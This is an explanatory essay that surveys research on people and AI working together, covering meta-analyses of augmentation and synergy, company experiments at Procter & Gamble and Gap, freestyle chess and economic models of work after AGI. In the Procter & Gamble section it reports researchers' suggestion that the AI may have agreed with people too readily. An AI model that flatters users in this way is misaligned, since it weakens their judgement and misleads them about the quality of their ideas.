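No known study measures the collective intelligence factor in groups of people and AI, though one may exist. Several recent studies come close to doing so.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) found that mixed groups of people and AI agents did better than groups of only one or the other, but it used a single word-guessing task. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) tested 26 three-person teams, 14 of which could use a language model, but only on forecasting. *Superminds Test* (2026) applies Woolley's approach to societies of AI agents.

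*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of situations, with 240 tasks and 18 models. Each model is scored only on tasks it can solve alone, so a failure reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of skill. In one type of task, a teammate who knows a crucial fact gets upset and withdraws, and the model has to bring them back in. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic managed this only 45% of the time. That could be a serious weakness if social perceptiveness matters as much in mixed groups as it seems to in human ones. But the upset teammate follows a script and the other teammates are AI models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how capable a group of people becomes when the model joins.

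Measuring the factor in mixed groups also wouldn't show whether AI had made them more capable, because the factor, like *g*, describes how test-takers differ from one another. If the same AI joined every group and added ten points to every score, all the groups would be more capable, but the correlations between tasks and the factor's share of the variance would stay the same. Researchers would have to compare the scores of groups with and without the AI. They would also have to give the AI the whole test alone, because a language model could probably brainstorm or copy out a text very well without a group.

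## What experiments with people and computers working together have found

### One person with one AI

Most experiments pair one person with one AI system. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 results for their 2024 review, from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, they found augmentation (people with AI did better than people alone) but not synergy (people with AI did better than either people or AI alone).

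People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone, with a g of −0.23.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called this "our most surprising finding". It is also an awkward one for the third premise of his argument, because he had hoped for groups that outdo every person and computer so far. But the average covers some very different results:

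| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People were better alone than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The AI was better alone than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People and AI had separate parts of the task | +0.22 | −0.42 to +0.87 |

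The result depends most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The experiment with fake hotel reviews, in which an AI's advice helped people but left them less accurate than the AI, also included a task with pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. But people were much better at identifying birds than at spotting fake reviews. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so its advice removed almost half of their errors and the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone.

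Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible. Another possible explanation is that people and the AI made more similar mistakes with the reviews than with the birds, which would have left less room for improvement.

The overall average partly reflects how often the AI was better alone. The effect was +0.46 when the human was better alone and −0.54 when the AI was, which averages to −0.23 if the AI was better in roughly 70% of the evidence. A different choice of tasks could easily have made the average positive. But as AI improves, it will be the stronger member more often, which makes synergy less likely in the long run.

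The advantage of creative tasks is less certain. Only 34 of the results came from such tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, although these results were significantly better than those from decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative work usually mixes parts that need insight with routine parts. A person can decide what a picture should show and leave the AI to fill in the details. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice.

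The review may understate what people and AI can do together. It left out tasks that neither can do alone, since there would be nothing to compare the pair with. Its standard for synergy is also slightly too strict, because it compares the pair with the higher of two measured averages, which chance tends to inflate.

### The same question with generative AI

The 2024 review mostly covered older systems that classify things or make predictions. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the papers, decide which qualified and extract the numbers. The system repeats the process on a schedule to keep the results current.

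The agents started with 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, which contained 1,955 results. Hardly any of these papers were in the earlier review, but the averages were similar, with g = 0.53 for augmentation and g = −0.35 for synergy.

The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 results, from 54 of the 451 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. These experiments may not be typical, since researchers can test an AI alone only on tasks it can finish by itself, and those are probably the tasks that least require human help.

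The update reproduces only some of the patterns from 2024:

| Feature | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI better alone than people | More augmentation, less synergy | More augmentation |
| Creating instead of deciding | More synergy | No synergy result in the text |
| Separate parts for people and AI | No clear effect | More augmentation and more synergy |
| AI explains its answers | No clear effect | More augmentation |
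| Participants recruited as online crowdworkers | No clear effect | Less augmentation |
| Type of data | Affected both | Affected augmentation |

The most encouraging finding from 2024, that an AI weaker than the person still helped, has not clearly been replicated. In the update, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger than the person, but not when the person was stronger. When the person is stronger, the gain over the person alone (augmentation) is also the gain over the better of the two (synergy), so a smaller augmentation is also a smaller synergy.

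The new result about dividing the work fits Malone's advice in the MIT Sloan article that each side should do what it does better. It also fits simple arithmetic, since giving each part of a two-part job to a specialist produces a better result than any method of choosing between two complete answers. But the statistical evidence is fairly weak. The p-value for synergy is 0.031, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two results of this strength could easily be due to chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as using easier tasks.

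Small experiments reported larger augmentation than large ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. A second test for missing studies found none. Removing the outliers lowered augmentation only to 0.45 and moved synergy to −0.20.

The agents could also have misread papers. An AI from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first decisions about which papers to read in full and 83% of the decisions about which to include, and it found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The researchers also checked samples of the same size themselves. These checks are small, but only a lot of errors would reverse the main results, which the researchers had already obtained by hand from different studies.

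### Whether people had a chance to learn

An AI's advice is most useful to people who know when it tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that most experiments never let people learn this. They recorded the design of each experiment in the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In a typical experiment, people attended one session, had no practice and answered about 30 questions without learning which answers were right.

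Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 in these conditions and −0.17 in the rest. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers:

| The AI explained its answers | Synergy (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 | 24 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | 148 |

People who get feedback can learn which explanations to distrust, but without it they may accept a wrong answer because the explanation is fluent. This could be part of the reason explanations made no clear difference overall in 2024.

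Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The 95% interval for synergy with both feedback and explanations runs from −0.18 to +0.48, so the true effect could be a loss. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback could have done better for some other reason.

If the AI is better than the person, and the person learns from feedback to accept its advice every time, the pair does exactly as well as the AI alone, so its synergy is zero. To get above zero, the person has to learn which answers to overrule, which is much harder to do in 30 questions. In many jobs, feedback also comes late or not at all. A recruiter, for example, rarely finds out how rejected candidates would have done.

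Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers use a statistical rule to combine the independent judgments of people and AI. Nobody then has to decide whether to believe the AI. Mixed groups also did better in Nagar and Malone's football prediction markets, where the market price combined the predictions. So part of the difficulty seems to come from asking a person to combine the answers.

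### Two people and an AI at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest experiments on teams, which took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the solutions without knowing who had used AI.

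| Who did the work | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person alone | Solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The AI made individuals more capable, which suggests that it can do some of what a colleague does.

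The evidence that AI improved the *pairs* is weaker. Their average rose from +0.24 to +0.39, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Once a person had the AI, adding a second person hardly changed the average.

In the last column, pairs with AI were more than twice as likely as a single person without AI to produce a top solution, but a pair uses two people. If two employees worked separately with the AI, each with a 7.7% chance of a top solution, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 14.8%, nearly the same as for the pair. The company would also get two solutions to choose from, although it would have to recognise the better one.

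The AI seemed to make people worse at choosing among ideas, but its ideas were good enough to make up for this. Everybody came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people who used AI and 20% for picking at random. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have agreed with people too readily, or that people may have understood ideas less well when they hadn't developed them themselves.

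Among people working alone, the AI's benefit was 0.43 standard deviations for employees who regularly developed products and 0.32 for the rest. Without AI, working in pairs helped only the employees who regularly developed products. The AI also more than doubled the length of the solutions, from about 380 words to almost 900 for individuals, and many people kept over three-quarters of the AI's sentences. The experts may have rated solutions written with AI higher partly because they were more detailed.

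Dell'Acqua and colleagues didn't have GPT-4 do the task by itself, so we can't tell whether any of the groups achieved synergy. The people who kept most of the AI's text may have added very little to it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also describe an earlier laboratory study in which adding an AI made teams perform worse, even though the AI was better than people at the task, because trust and coordination declined.

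### How people and AI work together

Two other experiments gave every participant an AI and varied how they worked with it. They show how much the way people work with AI matters, but because every participant had one, they can't show whether AI makes groups more capable.

In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 1,258 people each spent 40 minutes in a live workspace with an AI agent, making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or create a picture, but only the person could submit the advertisement. The researchers randomly gave each agent a "personality" by adding a line to its instructions, for example to make it more conscientious or agreeable.

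The teams made 7,266 advertisements, which 1,168 other people rated. Some matches helped, such as conscientious people with conscientious agents, but the largest effects came from bad matches. The quality of the advertisements was 0.39 standard deviations lower when an extraverted person worked with a conscientious agent, and 0.29 lower when a conscientious person worked with an agreeable agent. In the chat logs of the three worst combinations, the agents pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more.

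Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Advertisements whose text was one standard deviation better had a 7% higher click rate. At that rate, text that was 0.39 standard deviations worse would get about 3% fewer clicks, which is a small difference but one that matters to an advertiser.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., who worked in 194 pairs. Each pair had half an hour to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs could use Microsoft's Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet online, talk the plan through, and then have Copilot write the first draft from a transcript of their conversation.

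Pairs who had to follow the three steps did worse, scoring an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for pairs who followed their own methods. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 26 of those who had to follow the steps failed to produce a plan, compared with 4 of the unrestricted pairs.

This experiment has several weaknesses:

- All the unrestricted pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would need an effect about three times as large as any in earlier research to explain the whole gap.
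- A language model graded the plans and favoured long ones. The unrestricted pairs wrote 740 words on average and the others 454, and the difference in length accounts for about a third of the gap.
- Many pairs in the afternoon couldn't follow the steps, often because they failed to connect online. But even those who managed all three scored only 12.5.

The drop in quality is probably real, though perhaps smaller than it looks. It equals about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly twice the benefit of giving AI to individuals at Procter & Gamble. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a bad procedure can plausibly cancel out the benefit of a good tool. Farach and colleagues point out that their procedure was probably flawed in having Copilot write the first draft, although it knew much less about the company than the two people did.

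On the same day, employees did a writing task alone, after training that described the AI either as software or as a "thought partner". The two groups' average scores were too close to tell apart. More of those with the partner training got full marks (77%, compared with 62%), but fewer of them handed anything in, so the difference may just reflect who finished.

### Mixed groups that beat both people and AI

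Synergy does occur in larger groups, at least in a simple game. In the word-guessing experiment by Li and colleagues, players tried to find a hidden word such as "satellite". After each guess, they got a score for how close its meaning was to the target's. A player made ten guesses, then passed the best one to the next player, who continued from there. Each game lasted ten rounds.

In total, 503 people took part. Some played all ten rounds of a game alone, some played in relays of ten people, and some played in relays where each round went at random to a person or to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The people in the mixed relays didn't know AI was involved. Other relays used only the AI.

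The mixed relays had the highest average score, at 88 points, and the AI-only relays had the lowest, at 65. In 99% of its rounds, the AI guessed words close to the best one so far, even when that word was far from the target. Only 37% of the guesses in its games were distinct words. People changed direction when the clue they received was poor, which gave the next AI player a better starting point and a new area that it then searched efficiently.

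This explains why the AI did much better in mixed relays than it had alone, while people individually did no better than in relays of people. The people helped the AI break out of its habits.

The mixed relays' advantage over relays of people was mostly speed. The relays of people improved sharply around the seventh round and had caught up by the end. In games twice as long, the mixed relays might have had no lasting lead.

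Li and colleagues also tested whether mixing any two kinds of player would work as well. Relays that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 73, about a third of the way from the AI-only score to the score of relays that mixed people and AI. Making the AI's guesses more random didn't help. In this game, people contributed something that neither a second model nor more varied guesses could replace.

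The game leaves out most of what makes teamwork difficult. The players never discuss anything, nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI, and the score shows at once whether a guess was good. These conditions are unusually favourable for synergy and resemble those that Berger and colleagues recommend. A company could reproduce some of them, for example by having people and AI take turns improving a design that a computer can test.

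### From faster work to finished products

AI often speeds up individual tasks. Ju and Aral cite studies in which it cut the time for professional writing by 40% and made customer support staff 14% more productive on average. A firm benefits from this only if the faster work leads to more or better finished products.

In software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

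A calculation shows how this could happen. If writing code is 36% of the work needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.3 times as fast. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and agree that it is ready. The calculation leaves out the possibility that some of the extra code is of little use.

Coordination between teams can cause similar delays. Mollick, who worked on the Procter & Gamble experiment, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* that executives keep telling him a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, but their companies as a whole haven't. They say these teams disrupt the legal, marketing and engineering departments, which can't keep up.

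He thinks one reason is that AI products are made for one user at a time. A firm with 10,000 employees then has 10,000 private assistants, each with no information about what the others are doing. These are anecdotes, and executives who have bought a lot of AI have reasons to exaggerate its effects. But the anecdotes fit the survey in which nine out of ten executives had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment.

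None of this contradicts the experiments on pairs. An experiment usually ends when somebody hands in an answer, but in a firm the slow part of the work often starts then. In the MIT Sloan article, Malone advises redesigning the whole process, not just reassigning tasks within it. The Gap experiment is a warning that a redesign can also make things worse.

### Ideas that become more alike

Li and colleagues describe a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI helped individuals write more creatively but made their pieces more similar to one another. This trade-off is good for a single writer but may not be for a publisher who wants ten different stories.

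At Procter & Gamble, researchers working without AI proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI both proposed a similar mixture. Dell'Acqua and colleagues see this as breaking down barriers between departments, which is reasonable because the solutions were also better. But companies put a researcher and a marketer in the same team because they think differently. If each gets the other's perspective from the AI, the second person has less to add. That may be why pairs with AI were hardly better on average than individuals with AI.

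Using AI doesn't always reduce variety. In the same experiment, the gap in quality between a group's best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI. In the word-guessing game, 58% of the guesses in mixed relays were different words, compared with 37% for AI alone. People in mixed relays also tried more different words than people in relays without AI.

Li and colleagues report a similar pattern from a writing experiment by Shiiku and colleagues (2025), in which people and AI built on one another's work in a network. The AI did better at first, so a short experiment would have favoured it, but its output became less varied over time. The mixed groups started lower but gradually improved and kept more of their variety.

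The difference may come from who responds to whom. Ten people who each ask the same model for ideas are likely to get similar ones. If the people and the model take turns responding to one another's attempts, the people can keep taking the search in new directions.

### Whether better models make better groups

The most direct way to test whether newer models make groups more capable would be to give the same tasks to people with an older model, people with a newer one, and each model alone. Li and colleagues compared two models, but only in relays without people. GPT-5.1 scored 64 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65, so there was little difference that could carry over to a group with people. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* concludes that the people on a team matter more than the model's test scores, but it reports a small experiment on one kind of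 task.

Between the two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, augmentation fell from 0.64 to 0.53 and synergy from −0.23 to −0.35. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. They are also hard to interpret because, over the same period, AI went from mostly narrow classifiers to systems that can write, program and hold a conversation.

The lack of progress on synergy isn't surprising, because a better AI also raises the standard the pair has to beat. The augmentation figure is more puzzling. Its baseline is still people working alone, so it should have gone up if better machines improved the groups' performance.

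One explanation is that the two reviews cover different kinds of task. A narrow classifier from 2021 could be very good at the one task an experiment tested, so a far more general AI needn't be more accurate at it. AI's greater generality may let it help people with more tasks without helping them more on each one. Malone's second premise predicts this kind of progress, but an average of effect sizes can't measure it.

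The 2026 update offers some indirect evidence that the AI's ability matters. People improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI was better than they were at the task. Because this compares different experiments, it doesn't show that replacing a model with its successor would improve a particular team.

The experiments also lag behind the technology, because the update includes only peer-reviewed papers and peer review is slow. The Procter & Gamble experiment used GPT-4 in the summer of 2024 and appeared in its final form in 2026. Ju and Aral collected their data in October 2024, before the first full reasoning model came out. Even the word-guessing study used models from 2025. An average published in October 2026 therefore mostly describes people working with AI at least one generation old, and we can't learn much from it about teams that include something like GPT-6 Astra.

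## What people add once machines are general

In Malone's division of labour, people supply general intelligence, and machines supply knowledge and special skills. If machines become general as well, people need another reason to be in the group. Chess is a useful test case, even though chess programs aren't general, because they have been better than any person for about twenty years and people have tried hard to stay useful to them.

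### Chess teams

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov launched "advanced chess", in which each player can consult a computer during the game. According to *The Rise and Fall*, he wanted to combine human strategy with the computer's accurate calculation.

The best-known result came from a 2005 online tournament in "freestyle" chess, which allowed any mixture of people and computers. The entrants included several grandmasters working with computers, and the supercomputer Hydra. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won using three ordinary computers. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1381. Grandmasters are usually rated about 2500, so without computers Cramton could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster.

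The two amateurs explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, either from experience or because their programs agreed on them. Each analysed different lines, and then they compared the programs' evaluations. They knew how each program evaluated certain kinds of position, and that programs tend to miss what happens just beyond their search depth. In the decisive game, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they rejected a move that nearly every program ranked first. They thought Dobrov's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and the move they chose forced him to misplace his queen to do it.

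Kasparov concluded from the tournament that "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" (quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010). The tournament is weak evidence for this because most of the amateurs' opponents were also people with computers. Their win mainly suggests that they used computers better than the grandmasters did. Hydra's failure to reach the quarter-finals is more relevant, but ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* notes that the larger of its two versions had some human help. Software could also have done part of the amateurs' job, such as comparing two programs' evaluations.

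*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, covers many more games. He compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with about as many by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008, and used Stockfish 4, a program from 2013, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly less than their share of the top places for smallest errors. A team can match Stockfish more often and still have the same average error if its other moves are worse. The comparison was a little unfair to the teams, because about half of the computer performances came from matches with longer thinking times.

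People may therefore still have improved a good chess program slightly in 2008. No known study makes the same comparison with the much stronger programs of the past decade. Cramton and Stephen's advantage came partly from knowing where their programs went wrong, which helps less when programs make fewer mistakes. To improve a nearly perfect program's play, a person who overrules it must also almost never replace a good move with a worse one. People therefore probably now add little or nothing to a top program's play.

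### Comparative advantage

A chess move is a single decision, but a group can divide most work into parts. Economists have a standard argument that someone who is worse than the others at every part can still contribute.

Suppose a product needs one part A and one part B. In an hour, a machine can make 10 of either part, while a person can make 1 of part A or 5 of part B. In ten hours, the machine alone can make 50 products. If the person spends those ten hours making 50 of part B, the machine can spend 7.5 hours on part A and 2.5 on part B. Together they make 75 of each part, enough for 75 products. The person is slower than the machine at both parts, but the gap is smaller for part B, so that is where the person has a comparative advantage.

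However, each part the person makes saves the machine only six minutes. If the machine has to spend three minutes checking each one, the total falls to 62.5 products. If checking takes six minutes, there is no gain, because the machine could have made the part itself in that time.

A faster machine makes this problem worse:

| Machine's speed (parts an hour) | Products in ten hours, machine alone | With the person | Gain | Checking time per part that cancels the gain |
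|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 75 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 500 | 525 | 5% | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,025 | 0.5% | 3.6 seconds |

The person always adds 25 products, but a small mistake or a short conversation can now cost more than that.

The argument also assumes that machine time is scarce. If the owner can run another copy of the machine whenever there is more work, the person's work saves only the cost of running that copy. In the first row, ten hours of the person's work saves five machine hours, so at $2 per machine hour the work is worth at most $1 an hour. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses the comparison between people trading with an AI and ants trading with people. The ants might have something to offer because our time is limited, but they might not be able to live on what we would pay them.

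The example leaves out other costs too. The person needs somewhere to work, may waste materials, and has to hand the parts over. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* points out that economics as we know it depends on agents who can't share their internal states and who learn slowly. Machines that could copy skills directly from one another might have little need to trade among themselves. They could still gain from trading with people, but people would be by far their slowest trading partners.

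### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) what happens if computing power stays scarce but keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers, using a finite amount of computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian praise this economic definition in *Discussion* (2025) because it allows a rigorous analysis of AGI's effects.

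Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and doing science, while supplementary work might include crafts and hospitality.

Restrepo shows that machines must do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage. The number of people is roughly fixed, so if only people did one kind of bottleneck work, the amount done would be fixed too, and it would eventually hold back everything else. In the table above, the faster machines likewise make nearly all of part B as well as part A.

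If all work is bottleneck work, total output eventually becomes:

$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\Big)$$

- $Y$ is output.
- $Q$ is the economy's total computing power.
- $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$.
- $c_s$ is the computing power needed to replace one of them at the task where replacing them takes the most.
- $A$ is the output from one unit of computing power.

A person with skill $s$ adds exactly as much as $c_s$ units of computing power, and earns $A c_s$. People doing supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise machines would do that work.

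People could remain important for some time after somebody invents AGI. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about $10^{21}$. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain uses, then even on the lower estimate, replacing all eight billion people would take 80,000 times the computing power the world has now. At the recent growth rate of AI chips, 3.3-fold a year, computers would need nine or ten years to catch up. But an AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, so they could catch up much sooner.

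In Restrepo's model, people's share of income approaches zero in the long run. Total wages are still at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed".

Restrepo's boldest assumption is that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows you perfectly and can do everything the best human therapists do, and asks whether you would still insist on a human. Some people probably would, and Restrepo accepts that people may keep working in hospitality and live performance. But a waiter whom customers prefer only because he is human adds value to the restaurant without making it more intelligent.

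The model also separates the pace of invention from the pace of replacement. If computing power is scarce, people move out of automated tasks gradually, so even a sudden invention could have gradual effects. If it is plentiful, machines take over each task as soon as somebody works out how to automate it, and wages can jump up or down.

### Teams of people against copies of one machine

Restrepo's model doesn't represent how well people or machines work together. That question is central to *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that accompanies a shorter essay, *The Economics of Intelligence*. Imas, Koh and Legg distinguish competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how productivity changes as a group grows.

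In their example, a firm needs both coding and writing. Its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

Here $\bar{y}_1$ is the members' average skill at coding and $\bar{y}_2$ is their average skill at writing. Suppose a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores 1 for coding and 9 for writing. Each has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, but a team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5.

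An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the mixed team. Adding copies of the AI wouldn't help because they would all have the same strengths and weaknesses. A group of people could therefore outperform machines that are more capable than any of its members.

To see whether people would improve a team of AIs, we can apply the formula to three made-up models:

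| AI's skill at coding and writing | Copies of the AI alone | Three copies and one writer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 and 8 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 and 10 | 10.0 | 8.6 |

The writer helps the first AI, which has an uneven ability profile, but lowers the competence of the other two teams. The result in the middle row is suspicious, because she writes better than that AI. She lowers the score only because the formula averages in her poor coding, and a sensible manager would never ask her to code. The model therefore probably understates what a specialist can add to a strong AI.

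A firm's coordination score is the average of its members' scores, and ordinary workers in the example score 0.75. If the firm's score is below 1, output per worker eventually falls as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand over work. Output per worker keeps rising if the score is above 1.

Managing a group may be one of the most useful things people do. The example includes coordinators who are bad at both coding and writing but score 0.97 for coordination. They would earn 0.70 alone but earn 2.41 in a team, because they make everybody else more productive.

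However, machines might become better at coordination too. Copies of one model can share a single objective and pass on all of their work in progress without summarising it. Suppose an AI scores 1.02 for coordination. If more than about 7% of a firm's members are ordinary workers, the firm's average score falls below 1, and growth beyond a certain size again lowers output per member. People could then make a large group less capable by joining it. With human coordinators instead, the limit on ordinary workers is 40%.

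Current systems seem to be far from that threshold. Imas and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found it hard to get thousands of agents to divide up mathematical work, because agents trained together tend to end up working independently. The paper presents its results as possible scenarios, not forecasts, and treats when AI might cross the threshold as an empirical question. Imas argues that we should track coordination more closely, since most benchmarks don't measure it.

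### Knowledge, errors and bottlenecks

People may also know things that machines don't. A nurse may know that a patient hides her pain when her son is in the room, and a mechanic may know which engine makes an odd noise before it breaks. This is an advantage in information rather than intelligence, and a general machine with cameras, microphones and access to everybody's messages could learn much of what they know. It might need to ask each person only once. People would keep this advantage longest where knowledge is hard to put into words, where it changes every day, or where somebody will confide only in another person.

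People may also stay useful because they make different mistakes from machines. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation gives human groups a diversity that uniform groups can't match. People may also be better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models usually rated their confidence at 80–100%, whether or not they were right. But developers can improve a model's calibration or train several models to think differently. As machines improve, they also leave fewer mistakes for anybody to correct. In the word-guessing game, a second AI model was a poor substitute for people, but some future mixture of models might still replace them.

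A third possibility is that people do the tasks that slow down all the others. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of doing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so growth will depend on how much work people can afford to verify. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes Catalini's recommended arrangement as a sandwich, in which people decide what they want, machines produce it, and people check the result and take responsibility for it.

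This could make people who check the work very valuable for a while. But firms have most reason to automate the slowest stage, and AGI as Restrepo defines it could do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues are right about the long run only if people remain better at checking than machines, or if we have some other reason to want a person to do it. Margondai and colleagues also expect people to move towards specifying, verifying and overseeing work, but say this shift is still barely visible in labour-market data.

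### Setting goals and taking responsibility

The idea that people should set the goals goes back to 1960, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026). That year, J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would "set goals, form hypotheses, determine criteria, and perform evaluations", while computers did the routine work.

Licklider's list includes forming hypotheses, a skill at which a machine can become better than a person, but also setting goals, which is partly a matter of authority. Even if a hospital had an AI that could schedule operations better than any person, somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the sickest patients against those who have waited longest, and that decision can't be scored for accuracy.

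One objection is that the AI might be better than any manager at predicting what patients and the public would want after careful thought, and might also notice that two of the hospital's goals conflict. But predicting what people would choose doesn't give a machine the right to choose for them. We may want people to decide because they have to live with the results, even if they sometimes choose badly. This is the strongest version of Malone's 2024 reason for keeping people in the group.

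Responsibility can also matter without improving accuracy. An engineer who approves a bridge can lose her licence if it collapses, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives others someone to hold to account. But her signature provides little assurance if she can't check the design properly. If an AI produces 1,000 reports a day and each takes ten minutes to check, one person can check only 48 in eight hours. A firm may be tempted to have that person sign all 1,000. Catalini warns that deploying AI without proper checks could lead to a "hollow economy", in which output looks good on visible measures while its quality declines.

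### More capable groups and more capable people

A group can become more capable even if its members don't. Cramton and Stephen beat grandmasters by teaming up with computers, but this didn't make either of them a grandmaster.

People can also lose control of a group even as the group becomes more capable and they become richer. In Restrepo's model, workers as a whole earn at least as much as before AGI, but most income goes to the owners of computers. Workers also lose bargaining power, because a strike does little damage if their work isn't needed.

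More automation can still leave people in control. Tong describes a framework by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that treats automation and human control as separate scales. A digital camera measures the light and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still decides what picture to take.

To stay in charge of more complicated systems, people need enough skill to notice when something is wrong, and relying on a machine may weaken that skill. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After the doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Differences between the patients in the two periods could explain the drop. Research on calculators in classrooms, by contrast, found that they improved students' skills.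 The evidence from aviation is better established. Pilots who use automation largely keep their manual skills but become worse at working out what has failed and deciding what to do next.

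## How uncertain the forecasts are

Baskin reported in 2018 that Malone thought human-level AI was probably many decades away. Forecasts made since then range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because they are about different events. The date matters to Malone's argument because it determines how long groups have to learn to work with each new generation of machines.

### The record so far

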